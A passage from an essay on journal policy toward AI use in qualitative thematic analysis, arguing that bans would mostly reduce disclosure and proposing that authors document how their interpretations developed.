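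A ban enforced by journals would probably do less good than personal refusal. Many journal authors already don't disclose all their AI use, and a ban would give them another reason to hide it. Editors would struggle to catch them, because a list of themes looks much the same whether a person or a model produced it, and reflexive researchers rightly don't supply agreement scores that might look suspicious. Nobody seems to have measured whether bans reduce use or only disclosure. Some authors would comply, so a ban might prevent some outsourcing while making the rest harder to find.

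Journals could instead ask all authors, whether or not they used AI, to show how an interpretation developed. Braun and Clarke already want researchers to report what they did and decided rather than list generic phases. The historian might publish an early version of the theme about apology, the letter that changed it and the reflections written at the time. A dishonest author could have a model write this record afterwards, though dated notes would make that harder. The record would also show when a researcher had merely followed a checklist and reported that themes emerged, which is an older kind of outsourcing.
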